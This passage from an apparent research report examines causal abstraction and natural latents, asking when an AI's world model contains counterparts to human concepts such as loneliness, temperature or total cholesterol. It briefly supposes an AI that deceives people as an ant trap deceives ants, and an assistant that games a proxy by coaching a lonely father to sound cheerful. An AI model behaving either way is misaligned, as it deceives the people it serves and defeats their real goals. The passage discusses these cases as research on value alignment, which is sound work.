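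Beckers and Halpern found another problem in the earlier definition, which can let mistaken concepts into an abstraction. Suppose a variable is added to a model, with the value 1 in every state that actually arises and arbitrary equations for what would happen if it were 0. The variable could stand for whether ghosts are content. No state of the original model translates into a state with discontented ghosts, so the two routes always agree, and the model with ghosts counts as an abstraction of the model without them. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern require every state of the coarse model to be the translation of at least one state of the detailed model.

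### Marginalizing and merging

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any map giving each coarse variable its own separate group of detailed variables amounts to a marginalization, then a variable merge, then a value merge.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example that uses all of these operations. A study records the restaurant where each person ate, the dish, its carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the person's body mass index. A food scientist thinks that only the calories matter, and wants a coarse model with just the dish, the calories and the body mass index. The scientist drops the restaurant by *marginalization*, which removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects, so that predictions about the remaining variables stay the same. A *variable merge* joins carbohydrate, fat and protein into one variable,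 whose value is a list of three numbers. A *value merge* then treats lists with the same total calories as equal. Carbohydrate and protein have 4 calories per gram and fat has 9, so 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat both become 360 calories.

The coarse model is an abstraction only if meals with the same calories have the same effect on body mass. If 360 calories of fat and 360 calories of carbohydrate have different effects, the two routes give different results because of the value merge. Whether a merge is harmful depends on what the model is for. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model of this bird loses nothing by merging crimson with scarlet. It may even improve, since "the bird pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly implies that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. The same merge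 would be an error for a bird trained to peck only at crimson.

Geiger and colleagues developed their theory for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. The theory suits networks better than brains or the weather because researchers can measure and set every variable inside a network exactly. One of their examples is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Given 7 and 3, its three hidden units compute 7 − 3, 3 − 7 and 7 + 3, replacing any negative result with 0. The network then outputs half the sum of 4, 0 and 10, which is 7. Marginalizing the unit that adds and merging the other two leaves a single variable that is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 0 otherwise. The coarse model outputs the first number if this variable is 1 and the second if it is 0, which is how a person would describe the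 task.

The coarse model agrees with the network for every pair of inputs, but not under every intervention. Suppose a researcher kept the inputs at 7 and 3 but forced the two subtracting units to 0 and 4, as if the larger number had come last. The network would still output 7 (half of 0 + 4 + 10), but the coarse model would output 3. A claim that one model is an abstraction of another must therefore specify the interventions under which the two agree.

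### The human model as the coarse one

In interpretability research, the detailed model is the network, and researchers ask whether it computes with a certain concept. For the problem of values, the detailed model has to be the AI's model of the world, and the coarse model is the person's. If an abstraction map τ connects them, the person's utility function u can be applied to the AI's model by giving each state s the utility u(τ(s)). This is one way to make precise Wentworth's question of which functions of which variables correspond to a person's latent variables.

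In the earlier example of the woman who does not want her father to be lonely, the AI needs some function of its variables that rises when the neighbour moves away, that shortens the Sunday calls, and that otherwise behaves as she believes loneliness does. It doesn't need a variable called loneliness.

The AI's model is probably more detailed than hers in most respects, but it may be coarser in some. Training may have left it with a direct link from the neighbour's departure to shorter calls, with her father's loneliness marginalized out. It could still predict the calls just as accurately, but it would lack the one thing she cared about. Neither model would then be an abstraction of the other, though both could be abstractions of a richer model that contains his loneliness as well as the AI's extra detail.

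The remaining variables sometimes still determine the value of a marginalised one. In the network that picks the larger number, for example, the inputs determine the adding unit's value. Demski's example of depression may be like this, if the sixth variable only summarised the other five. But loneliness may also depend on something that the AI's model leaves out, such as how fond the father was of his neighbour. Then the same values of the remaining variables can occur with different degrees of loneliness, so no function of those variables can recover it.

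### Some accurate model, or none

Beckers and Halpern compare two given models and do not discuss what to conclude about a concept when no map exists. The definitions below, which are original to this report, extend their condition to cover that question.

Take a human concept together with the claims that define it, such as what causes it, what it causes and how people measure it. Let f be a function of the variables in some model M. Call f *suitable* if all of those claims hold in M when f takes the concept's place, for every intervention that the claims cover. Call M *accurate* if its predictions about the variables it contains are true, including its predictions about interventions. Then:

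- The AI *represents* the concept if some f on its present model is suitable.
- The concept is an *omitted variable* if no f on the AI's present model is suitable, but **there is** a richer, accurate model with a suitable f.
- The concept is *mistaken* if **every** accurate model lacks a suitable f.

An AI with an accurate model has no suitable f in either of the last two cases, so its present model looks the same from outside in both. The definitions differ only in whether they refer to some accurate model or to all accurate models. They also allow the AI to be wrong. If a chatbot used bixonimania to predict who will have sore eyes, it would represent the concept, but the concept would still be mistaken.

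One accurate model with a suitable f is enough to prove that a concept is not mistaken. A single fact can sometimes prove that a concept is mistaken, because every accurate model must be consistent with that fact, including models that nobody has built yet. Suppose a farmer believes that her offerings make her ancestors' ghosts content, and that contented ghosts always bring a good harvest. One year she makes the offerings, but no rain falls and the crops fail. Any accurate model that covers that year includes the offerings and the failed crops. No choice of f can reconcile her claims with such a model, because they predict a good harvest however we interpret the contentment of ghosts.

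If the farmer had believed only that offerings please the ghosts, with no further consequences, the function "she has made the offerings" would be suitable, since it responds to the offerings exactly as the ghosts' contentment is supposed to. But nobody would accept that the ghosts' contentment is just the fact that she made the offerings. She also believes that ghosts are dead people with feelings, and the definition has to count such beliefs among the claims. The choice of f also has to be limited, because unrestricted maps can match almost any two models. The causal equations alone do not determine how much of what someone believes about a thing belongs to its definition.

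Researchers also have not settled which kind of match to require. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus about which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together, to bring many of the existing notions into one scheme. In their scheme, a model is used to answer *queries*, such as what will happen if someone sets a certain variable. An abstraction pairs queries of a detailed model with queries of a coarser one. Translating a detailed state into the coarser model and then answering the coarse query must give the same result as answering the detailed query and then translating that answer. Category theorists call such a family of translations a *natural transformation*.

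Beckers and Halpern run the pairing upward, from particular interventions in the detailed model to coarse ones. It can also run downward, from a general query in the coarse model to the detailed queries that answer it. Lorenz and Tull argue that many familiar kinds of abstraction are fundamentally downward, although most papers present them as upward. The downward direction is closer to what an assistant has to do when someone asks it for help in her own terms.

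Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter match, in which each mechanism of the coarse model has to correspond to some part of the detailed model. How often ordinary abstractions meet this standard is still an open question. The caloric theory's explanation of why a heated gas expands shows why the standard might matter. The explanation can pass a test that compares only the models' answers, but it fails the stricter one because nothing in the modern account corresponds to the caloric fluid's self-repelling particles. Chang and Psillos disagreed about much the same issue.

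None of these definitions includes a method for finding f. Xia and Bareinboim point out that earlier definitions let a modeller check whether one given model is an abstraction of another, but modellers seldom have either model, only limited data. They train neural networks to learn a coarse causal model from detailed data. Their basic method still needs someone to specify which variables to group together, although a variant relaxes this requirement.

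### Why "set total cholesterol to 200" has no single effect

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that combines components with different effects. Blood carries cholesterol mainly in low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which people usually regard as protective. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is LDL + HDL and that a person's risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL.

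| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Ben | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Imagine a doctor who believes that total cholesterol determines the risk of heart disease. He claims that total cholesterol is the total a blood test reports, and that people with the same total cholesterol have the same risk. A suitable f would have to satisfy both claims. It must give Anna and Ben the same value, 200, to satisfy the first. The second claim then implies that their risk scores are equal, but they are 250 and 100, so no f is suitable. A richer model wouldn't help, because any accurate model has to allow for both Anna and Ben.

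For the same reason, the instruction "set the total to 200" has no definite effect on risk. Suppose that everyone in two trials starts with an LDL of 180 and an HDL of 60, which makes a total of 240 and a risk score of 300. The diet in the first trial lowers LDL by 40, which brings the total to 200 and the score down to 220. The diet in the second lowers HDL by 40, which also brings the total to 200 but raises the score to 340. The first trial would show that lowering total cholesterol protects the heart and the second that it does harm, and each result would be correct for the diet tested. Researchers who had only the total would have trouble explaining the disagreement. More generally, Beckers and Halpern advise modellers not to replace X, Y and Z with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

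The doctor's concept conflates two real quantities. If he gives up the claim about risk, total cholesterol is just LDL + HDL. If he instead gives up the claim about the blood test, the concept can become 2 × LDL − HDL, or anything else that rises and falls with it, and this quantity does determine the risk. The concept of caloric split in a similar way. Someone who wants low total cholesterol has to decide which of the two quantities she wants to be low, and presumably it is the one that affects her heart.

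Suppose that an AI's model tracks LDL and HDL but contains nothing about pain, and that one of its users wants to be free of chest pain. Another patient with the same LDL of 150 and HDL of 50 as Anna might have severe chest pain while Anna has none. Any function of LDL and HDL would give both patients the same value, so none can be pain. The model therefore has no suitable f for pain, just as it has none for total cholesterol. If engineers add the activity of the patients' nerves and brains, and what the patients feel, a suitable f becomes available for pain, provided that the ordinary concept of pain is sound, which Dennett denied. The same additions don't provide one for total cholesterol, because Anna and Ben still have the same total and different risks.

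### How much error, and over what range?

If a concept had to fit exactly, nearly every concept outside mathematics would be mistaken. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) that high-level scientific models are generally only approximations. They discuss El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues used detailed measurements of wind speed and sea surface temperature from a grid of locations to learn a coarse model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to what people commonly call El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but did not match the detailed model exactly.

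Beckers and colleagues measure such a mismatch by the distance between where the two routes end. They take the greatest distance over all contexts and all allowed interventions. If this is at most α, the coarse model is an *approximate abstraction* to within α. When α is 0, the fit is exact.

Suppose the doctor uses the rule that risk is 1.25 times total cholesterol. The rule is exactly right for people whose LDL makes up three quarters of the total, such as Anna, whose score is 250. If every treatment he can prescribe keeps the LDL share between 70% and 80%, the true score at a total of 200 lies between 220 and 280, so he is never wrong by more than 30. But if one of the treatments can produce Ben's even split, the doctor's error at that total can reach 150. Whether total cholesterol is a good concept can therefore depend on how much the available treatments can change the LDL share, even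 when the biology is the same.

The greatest error can also mislead if the cases that produce it are rare. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If nine in ten treatments that set the total to 200 produce Anna's split and one in ten produces Ben's, the doctor's average error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 150 = 15. That may be acceptable for planning population health, but one patient in ten still gets treatment for a risk he does not have. Beckers and colleagues also describe measures for people who care mainly about the chance of a serious error. If errors above 50 count as serious, the doctor has a one in ten chance of making one.

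The choice of distance depends on what the modeller cares about. Beckers and colleagues mention one researcher who gives no weight to errors about gender because she is not interested in gender, and another who does the same for height. When an AI serves someone else, this choice is a judgement about that person's values. A developer who gives no weight to errors about her father's loneliness could report an excellent fit between the AI's model and her own.

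The definitions therefore have to include a tolerance and a range of interventions. A concept is mistaken at a given tolerance and range if no accurate model has a function that fits the concept within that tolerance across that range. Newton's "mass" fits at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light if one quantity must have all the properties Newton attributed to mass. Caloric matches energy in some situations and entropy in others, and fails only when one quantity has to cover both. This pattern is typical of a conflated concept, which can be fitted well within each of several ranges but not by a single function across all of them.

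Restricting the range of allowed interventions can be reasonable. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object above the ground whose detailed model contains its velocity v, height h and mass m. The coarse model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass leaves any pair of energies possible, given a suitable velocity and height, so the derived translation treats it as no intervention at all. But if v and h are both 1, doubling the mass from 1 to 2 in the detailed model raises the kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 and the potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62, while the energies in the coarse model stay the same. The two models agree again if the modeller allows only interventions that set the velocity, height and mass together, and nobody would conclude from this restriction that energy is a mistaken concept.

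But restricting the range of cases can also protect a mistaken concept. If the farmer counts only the years when she makes her offerings and the rain comes, her belief in the ghosts' contentment is never wrong. She has chosen that range by looking at where the belief succeeds, and within it the belief makes no difference to what she should expect. A doctor who knows that his treatments preserve the LDL share can state his range in advance, and someone else can check it.

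The range in which a concept works usually reflects what people can do. Setting a room to 70°F normally means making it comfortable throughout. Beckers and colleagues point out that people do not mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average is 70°F. People don't need to rule this out, because an ordinary heater has a fan that spreads the warmth. An AI system with other means of heating the room might reach the same average in a way no ordinary heater could, and "the temperature of the room" would then be a poor guide to whether anyone in it was comfortable. A concept can be adequate for everything people have done with it and still fail when a more capable system acts on it.

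## When is a human concept guaranteed to have a counterpart?

Checking whether one causal model is an abstraction of another requires examining both. A person who wants help from an AI usually can't examine its model, which may not exist yet. It would help to know in advance that a concept will have a counterpart in any model that predicts the same things. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem that gives conditions under which a counterpart is guaranteed.

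The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same environment. They assign the same joint probability distribution to two parts of it, the observables X₁ and X₂, but may explain these observables with entirely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses. In the problem of values, Alice is the person and Bob is the AI.

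### Temperature as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. An observer who finds fast molecules in the first chunk will expect fast ones in the second, so X₁ and X₂ are not independent.

Temperature explains this dependence. Once the observer knows the temperature, examining the first chunk tells her nothing more about the second. In symbols, with Λ for the temperature:

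P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Temperature also meets a second condition, *redundancy*, because each chunk has enough molecules to reveal the temperature by itself. There is a function f₁ that gives the temperature from the first chunk and a function f₂ that gives it from the second:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that meets both conditions. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes it as capturing "all and only" the information that the two observables share. Mediation ensures that it captures all of this information, and redundancy ensures that it captures nothing else.

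The theorem applies when Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between the observables. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

### Why Bob's model must contain it

Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature, simplified to "hot" or "cold", and that when Bob's latent has value b, the temperature is hot with probability p. Bob's latent mediates, so the two chunks are independent given b. Temperature readings from the two chunks would then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). But Alice is certain that the readings always agree, and Bob makes the same predictions about the chunks as she does. So 2p(1 − p) must be 0, and p must be 0 or 1. This holds for every value of Bob's latent, so the temperature is a function of his latent.

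The proof in the other direction uses the fact that Bob may choose any latent that mediates. X₁ itself mediates, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. So if Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

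For example, Alice's latent might be the temperature together with the position of one particular molecule in the first chunk. Her latent still mediates. But if Bob uses X₂, his latent doesn't determine where that molecule is, so hers is no longer guaranteed to have a counterpart in his model.

### Concepts that are only nearly natural

Exact natural latents are rare. *A Visual Guide* uses a sample of flowers in which the tulips are red and less than a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over a metre and a half. Species explains why height and colour go together, and a botanist can tell the species from either. If the sample included a single yellow tulip, the botanist could no longer always tell the species from colour, and the sample would have no exact natural latent.

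The theorem therefore needs an approximate version, which Wentworth and Lorell state in terms of *conditional entropy*. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once someone knows X. It is 0 if X settles Y, and 1 if Y remains as open as the toss of a fair coin. The approximate theorem states that

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_red is the most uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when only one of the observables is known, and ε_med measures the dependence between the observables that Bob's latent does not explain.

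Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The coin's bias explains all the dependence between the batches, so ε_med is 0. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but rather loose.

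Some useful concepts fail redundancy in a different way. Suppose that below a certain temperature a bathroom mirror fogs up and people in the room get goose pimples. Someone who sees the fogged mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by checking her arms for goose pimples, but she still doesn't know exactly how cold it is. Wentworth and Lorell call the exact temperature a *stochastic* natural latent. The theorem does not guarantee that Bob's model will contain it, but it does cover the coarser variable "cold enough to fog the mirror", which either observable reveals.

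In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted an attempted proof that every stochastic natural latent comes with a coarser deterministic one, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. The translation theorem does not rely on that step, but without it the theorem might have applied to far fewer concepts.

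A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had produced it with the help of language models and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. A commenter who had independently formalised the same conjecture used Lorell's files to prove that version too. The proof shows that the coarser latent's total error is at most a constant C times the stochastic latent's, and Lorell's C was 1,771. If the stochastic latent's total error is 0.01 bits, the coarser latent's is guaranteed to be at most about 17.7 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept, whose uncertainty can never exceed 1 bit. Commenters have since reduced C to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the limit to 0.96 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2, which would lower it to 0.02 bits and make the result useful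 in practice.

### Which assumption fails?

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss mistaken concepts or omitted variables, but applying the theorem to them suggests that the two tend to violate different assumptions.

Suppose the farmer who makes offerings to her ancestors' ghosts for the sake of the harvest also believes that the crops always fail without offerings. In her model, the ghosts' contentment is a perfect natural latent. She can infer it from either the offerings or the harvest, and it explains why the two go together. But an AI that knows about rainfall predicts that the harvest doesn't depend on the offerings. Its model needs no latent to connect them, so it contains nothing from which anyone could work out whether the ghosts are content. The guarantee doesn't apply because the farmer and the AI disagree about the observables. A concept can therefore be as natural as temperature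 in the model of the person who holds it and still be mistaken.

Not every disagreement has this effect. The proof requires the two readings of Alice's latent to match in Bob's model, but she need not be right about how often each value occurs. If a woman overestimates how often her father is lonely, her mistake does not undermine the concept of loneliness. The farmer, by contrast, is wrong about whether the two signs of contentment go together at all.

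A concept can also be guaranteed a counterpart even if its holder is wrong about what it refers to. "Rich in phlogiston" is close to natural over a metal's behavior in fire and its behavior in acid. Schurz's correspondence theorem rests on much the same idea, but the entropy version also allows exceptions such as copper, if they are uncommon.

An omitted variable may be natural over observables that the AI does not model. Suppose a man's diary and his conversations with his doctor each reveal whether he is lonely, and his loneliness explains everything they have in common. An AI trained only on telephone records makes no predictions about the diary or the doctor, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If engineers add both sources and the AI learns to predict them jointly as well as his daughter can, its latents must determine whether he is lonely. Adding rainfall, offerings and harvests to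 a model would not guarantee a counterpart for the ghosts.

Some real things are not natural over any pair of observables. What someone was thinking just before he fell asleep may not leave traces in two separate places, though it is as real as the temperature of the bedroom and may matter more to his wife. Without redundancy, a counterpart is not guaranteed but may still exist. For example, if Bob happens to use the complete state of the first chunk of gas as his latent, he can find Alice's molecule. If a concept is not natural, translating it depends on which latents the other agent happens to use, but this is not evidence that the concept is mistaken.

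### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem compares what two agents predict about the world as they find it, and does not cover what happens when one of them intervenes. Suppose the father's tone of voice on the telephone and his diary each reveal whether he is lonely. The theorem allows an AI to use his tone of voice as its latent, and "he sounds cheerful" is then a good counterpart of "he is not lonely" until an assistant coaches him to sound cheerful. The definitions from causal abstraction exclude this counterpart because they require the match to hold under every intervention in the range. A translation based on the theorem alone could therefore fail when the AI starts to act on it.

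The agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, each accurate to within a tenth of a degree. Alice treats the two readings as her observables and can tell the approximate temperature from either. Bob records the same data as the average of the readings and the difference between them. The difference contains only the thermometers' errors, so Bob can't tell the temperature from it, and the temperature is not redundant over his pair. Both pairs contain the same information, but temperature is a natural concept only under Alice's division. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption explicitly and add that the agents may still disagree about other observables.

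People have thousands of concepts at different levels of generality, whereas the theorem covers a single latent. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers the more general case. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains it with points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model of the points has a variable for the centre of each cluster and a more general variable for the centre of each group. In a perfect condensation, you can work out every variable that contributes to an observation from that observation alone. If two agents both have perfect condensations, each concept in one agent's model, *together with the more general concepts above it*, is a function of the matching set in the other agent's model.

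This is a weaker guarantee than a match between individual concepts. One agent might record where a cluster lies on the plane, while the other records how far it lies from the centre of its group. Neither variable alone determines the other, but each agent can work out the other's variable by also using the group's centre. Similarly, an AI might have no single variable that matches "spaniel", even though "spaniel", "dog" and "animal" would translate easily together. The summary shows that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement result for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. *Research Directions in Condensation* still calls for better-developed examples to which his theorems would apply.

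### Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. The theorem does not prove this, since an AI could satisfy its conditions by using the whole of X₁ as its latent. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect an AI to use a natural latent instead. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every observable reveals, so a system that must work with some of its inputs missing will tend to track it.

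They also argue that because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could plausibly mean. They cite research that has found many humanly recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggesting that different networks largely converge on common representations.

Critics accept that today's networks converge but attribute this instead to the human choices and senses that shape their training data. The networks learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, about things of a size that people can see and handle. Cameras record the light that human eyes detect. Two networks trained on such data may agree on "car" because both have learned how people photograph and describe cars. A network trained only on folding proteins or on the distribution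 of galaxies might form concepts with no human equivalent. Adding more datasets would not settle the matter, they argue, because people also decided what those datasets should measure.

The theorem is compatible with this objection, since *A Visual Guide* stresses that a latent is natural only relative to a dataset. If someone painted every tulip blue, for example, the natural way to sort the flowers would change. The two sides disagree about how often different minds will share observables and divide them in the same way. Both expect a good deal of overlap for systems trained mainly on what people have written and photographed. The critics' explanation gives no reason to expect this overlap to last if developers come to rely on other kinds of data.

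Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts that the overlap extends to the concepts that matter most. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) put a 10–20% probability on Yudkowsky being basically right about this. Wentworth wrote that if Yudkowsky is right, a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable, because nobody could state a human goal in the terms such a system uses. Even if a translation existed, it might be too long to fit in the system.

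Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because what is easy depends on who is trying, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He puts human values in the same category, along with *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

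A commenter answered that anything that predicts people well has to model what goes on inside them, so it should have fairly explicit variables for what they value. The theorem gives this answer some support. For example, how long readers spend on a page and how well they can explain it afterwards may each show whether they found it easy. If so, an AI that predicts both would have latents that determine whether they found it easy. But the AI could represent what people find easy without sorting its own tasks by how easy people would find them. Yudkowsky's worry then becomes less about whether a counterpart exists and more about whether the AI would use it when it acts. The commenter also saw no reason to expect that it would by default.

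Nobody has worked out whether the concepts in dispute are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or beauty. Its author wants to construct the latents slowly and more rigorously for a wider range of examples, and regards convergence as an empirical claim that researchers will eventually learn to test.

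Readers of the post suggested some difficult additions. Chairs vary so much in shape that they may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them, which would make "chair" a different kind of concept from "dog". Honesty may be harder still. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, presumably because people don't see ants as creatures they communicate with. The reader who raised this example worried that a far more capable AI might see people the same way. Such an AI could predict exactly which acts people would call dishonest and still have a concept of honesty that didn't apply to its dealings with them.

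## How could anyone tell which case a missing concept is?

Suppose researchers search the model of an AI trained on telephone records and find no counterpart for loneliness. The model may have a counterpart in a form that their method can't detect. Loneliness may be an omitted variable or a mistaken concept. The AI's model may also be wrong. For example, if most old people in its records who kept their calls short were busy, the AI may treat short calls as a sign of a full life. Then no function of its variables would behave as loneliness should, even if it had all the variables it needed.

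| Why the search found nothing | What would make a counterpart appear |
|---|---|
| The search was too weak | A better search of the same model |
| The AI omits the variable | New data or new variables |
| The AI has a false picture | Correcting the relations between its variables |
| The concept is mistaken | Nothing |

Which explanation is more likely depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI will probably keep the concepts people use for dogs and tables, because the features people already go by may be the best way to predict what counts as a dog. If a search for "dog" finds nothing, the search is therefore the first thing to suspect. AI is less likely to keep theoretical concepts, since people have replaced their own physics several times since the ancient Greeks but have kept much the same idea of a dog. The essay also mentions concepts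 invented for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. An AI that has never needed to follow a game might lack that concept even though nothing is wrong with the concept.

### Adding data and searching again

The most direct test is to give the AI more to model, retrain it and repeat the search. Engineers could add the father's diary, his conversations with his doctor, and a record of how often he leaves the house. If a counterpart to loneliness then appears, and it isn't an artefact of the search, loneliness was an omitted variable.

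If nothing appears, the engineers may have added the wrong data, so no number of failed searches can prove that a concept is mistaken. A failure is stronger evidence when the new data cover everything people regard as a sign or effect of the thing. For the farmer's ghosts, that would include offerings, rainfall, harvests and perhaps her dreams about dead relatives.

More data of the same kind may not help. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object that circles a fixed centre at radius 1 and speed 1. Either an inverse-square attraction, such as gravity, or a spring-like pull that grows with distance would produce this motion, so even an endless, perfect recording of the orbit cannot show which force is acting. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would show which it is, because the object would accelerate inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square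 law and at 2 under the spring law.

In their example, the two laws put the object about 0.14 apart after 0.4 units of time. Suppose the instrument's typical error is 0.1 and the experimenter picks whichever law comes closer to the reading. She would be wrong about one time in four after a single release, but only about one time in 70 if she averaged ten releases. Repeating the circular orbit ten times would not help her tell the laws apart. Yuan and Liu prove that, under some technical assumptions, a learner can recover the true law to any accuracy exactly when some permitted experiment separates every pair of candidates. Before engineers collect more data for an AI, they should therefore work out where a world with the missing variable would look different from one without it.

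Engineers should also be careful about training the AI on labels for the concept itself. A network trained on an eighteenth-century chemist's estimates of phlogiston would learn to reproduce them, and a search would then find "phlogiston" inside it. Better evidence that the concept is real would be that the new variable helps the AI predict other things.

Experiments on orbits provide some evidence. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits, and had some of them also output each planet's angular momentum during training. Those transformers forecast positions better even though they did not use the angular-momentum output when forecasting, so learning about the quantity had apparently improved the rest of the model. But a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not automatically make long forecasts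 more reliable, so a network can learn to output a quantity and still make little use of it.

### Do human judgements predict anything extra?

Another test is to see whether people who use the concept can predict something that the AI can't. Let J be the daughter's judgement of whether her father is lonely, Z the AI's variables, and Y some later event, such as whether he drops out of his weekly card game. *Conditional mutual information* measures how much J reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z:

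I(J; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, J)

The terms on the right are conditional entropies, which measure the uncertainty that remains about Y without the daughter's judgement and with it. Suppose that, given the telephone records alone, the father has a 50% chance of dropping out, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The daughter judges him lonely half the time. He drops out in 80% of the cases where she judges him lonely and in 20% of the others. Her judgement reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it supplies 0.28 bits of information that the records do not.

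A positive result shows that the AI's variables leave something out, though it may not be what the person thinks. After walking across dry fields, the farmer might say that her ancestors' ghosts are restless. Her remark would help an AI with no weather data predict the harvest.

To find out what the judgement reflects, researchers can ask the person what she based it on, add that information to the AI's data, and measure again. Once the data include soil moisture, the farmer's remarks about ghosts should add nothing. Once they include the father's diary and his conversations with his doctor, his daughter's judgement may add nothing either. A new search can still distinguish the two cases. It should find a function of the AI's variables that has the causes and effects the daughter attributes to loneliness, whereas in the farmer's case it finds soil moisture, which doesn't fit the idea of a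 ghost as a dead person with feelings.

A result of zero therefore has three possible explanations. The AI may already have the information, in which case researchers who found no counterpart should suspect that their search missed it. The concept may be empty, or it may name something real that has no effect on the event they chose to predict, as a man's last thought before he falls asleep has no effect on his card game. Researchers should try many events, especially those that the person says depend on what the concept names.

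When there are few cases, some judgements will match the events by chance, and estimates of conditional mutual information tend to be too high. Researchers can shuffle the judgements among cases that look the same to the AI to see how large a value chance alone produces. The judgement can also bring about the event. A farmer who thinks the ghosts have abandoned her may stop weeding, and her belief will then predict a poor harvest whether or not ghosts exist. It is safer to collect the judgements from someone who cannot act on them.

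### Do different ways of changing it have the same effect?

If a concept names a single quantity, changing that quantity should have the same effect however someone does it. Total cholesterol failed this test because lowering LDL and lowering HDL had opposite effects on risk.

The result also depends on which effects people check. A hot bath or hard stirring with paddles can warm a flask of water from 20°C to 30°C. Either way, the water expands by the same amount and will then melt coconut oil, which supports the concept of temperature. But a caloric theorist also claims that any heat the water gains must have left something else. The bath does cool as it warms the flask, whereas stirring can warm the water without anything else cooling, and this counts against caloric.

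Two methods of reducing loneliness may have different effects for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Suppose the father says that a weekly visitor and a place in a choir both make him less lonely, but only the choir improves his sleep. Singing might tire him out. Researchers could check whether people who were never lonely also sleep better after joining a choir. If they don't, "lonely" may cover two conditions, such as having nobody to confide in and having too little company, and the choir may relieve only one of them. Or the father's reports may be a poor measure of how lonely he is.

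When two methods have the same effect, the concept works as one variable for those methods, although a third method could still split it. The shared effect must also be nonzero to support the concept. If the farmer tries to please her ancestors with grain and with prayer, and neither changes the harvest, the two methods agree, but their agreement is evidence against her concept.

Sometimes nobody can run the test. Driesch's followers had no independent way to raise or lower an embryo's entelechy, so they had nothing to compare. Researchers cannot ethically make people lonely to see what happens. They would have to compare events that happen anyway, such as a neighbour moving away and a friend dying, and those differ in many other ways.

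### Searches that find too much

All of this assumes that a search finds a counterpart only when one exists. Recent experiments suggest that many searches can seem to find one when none exists.

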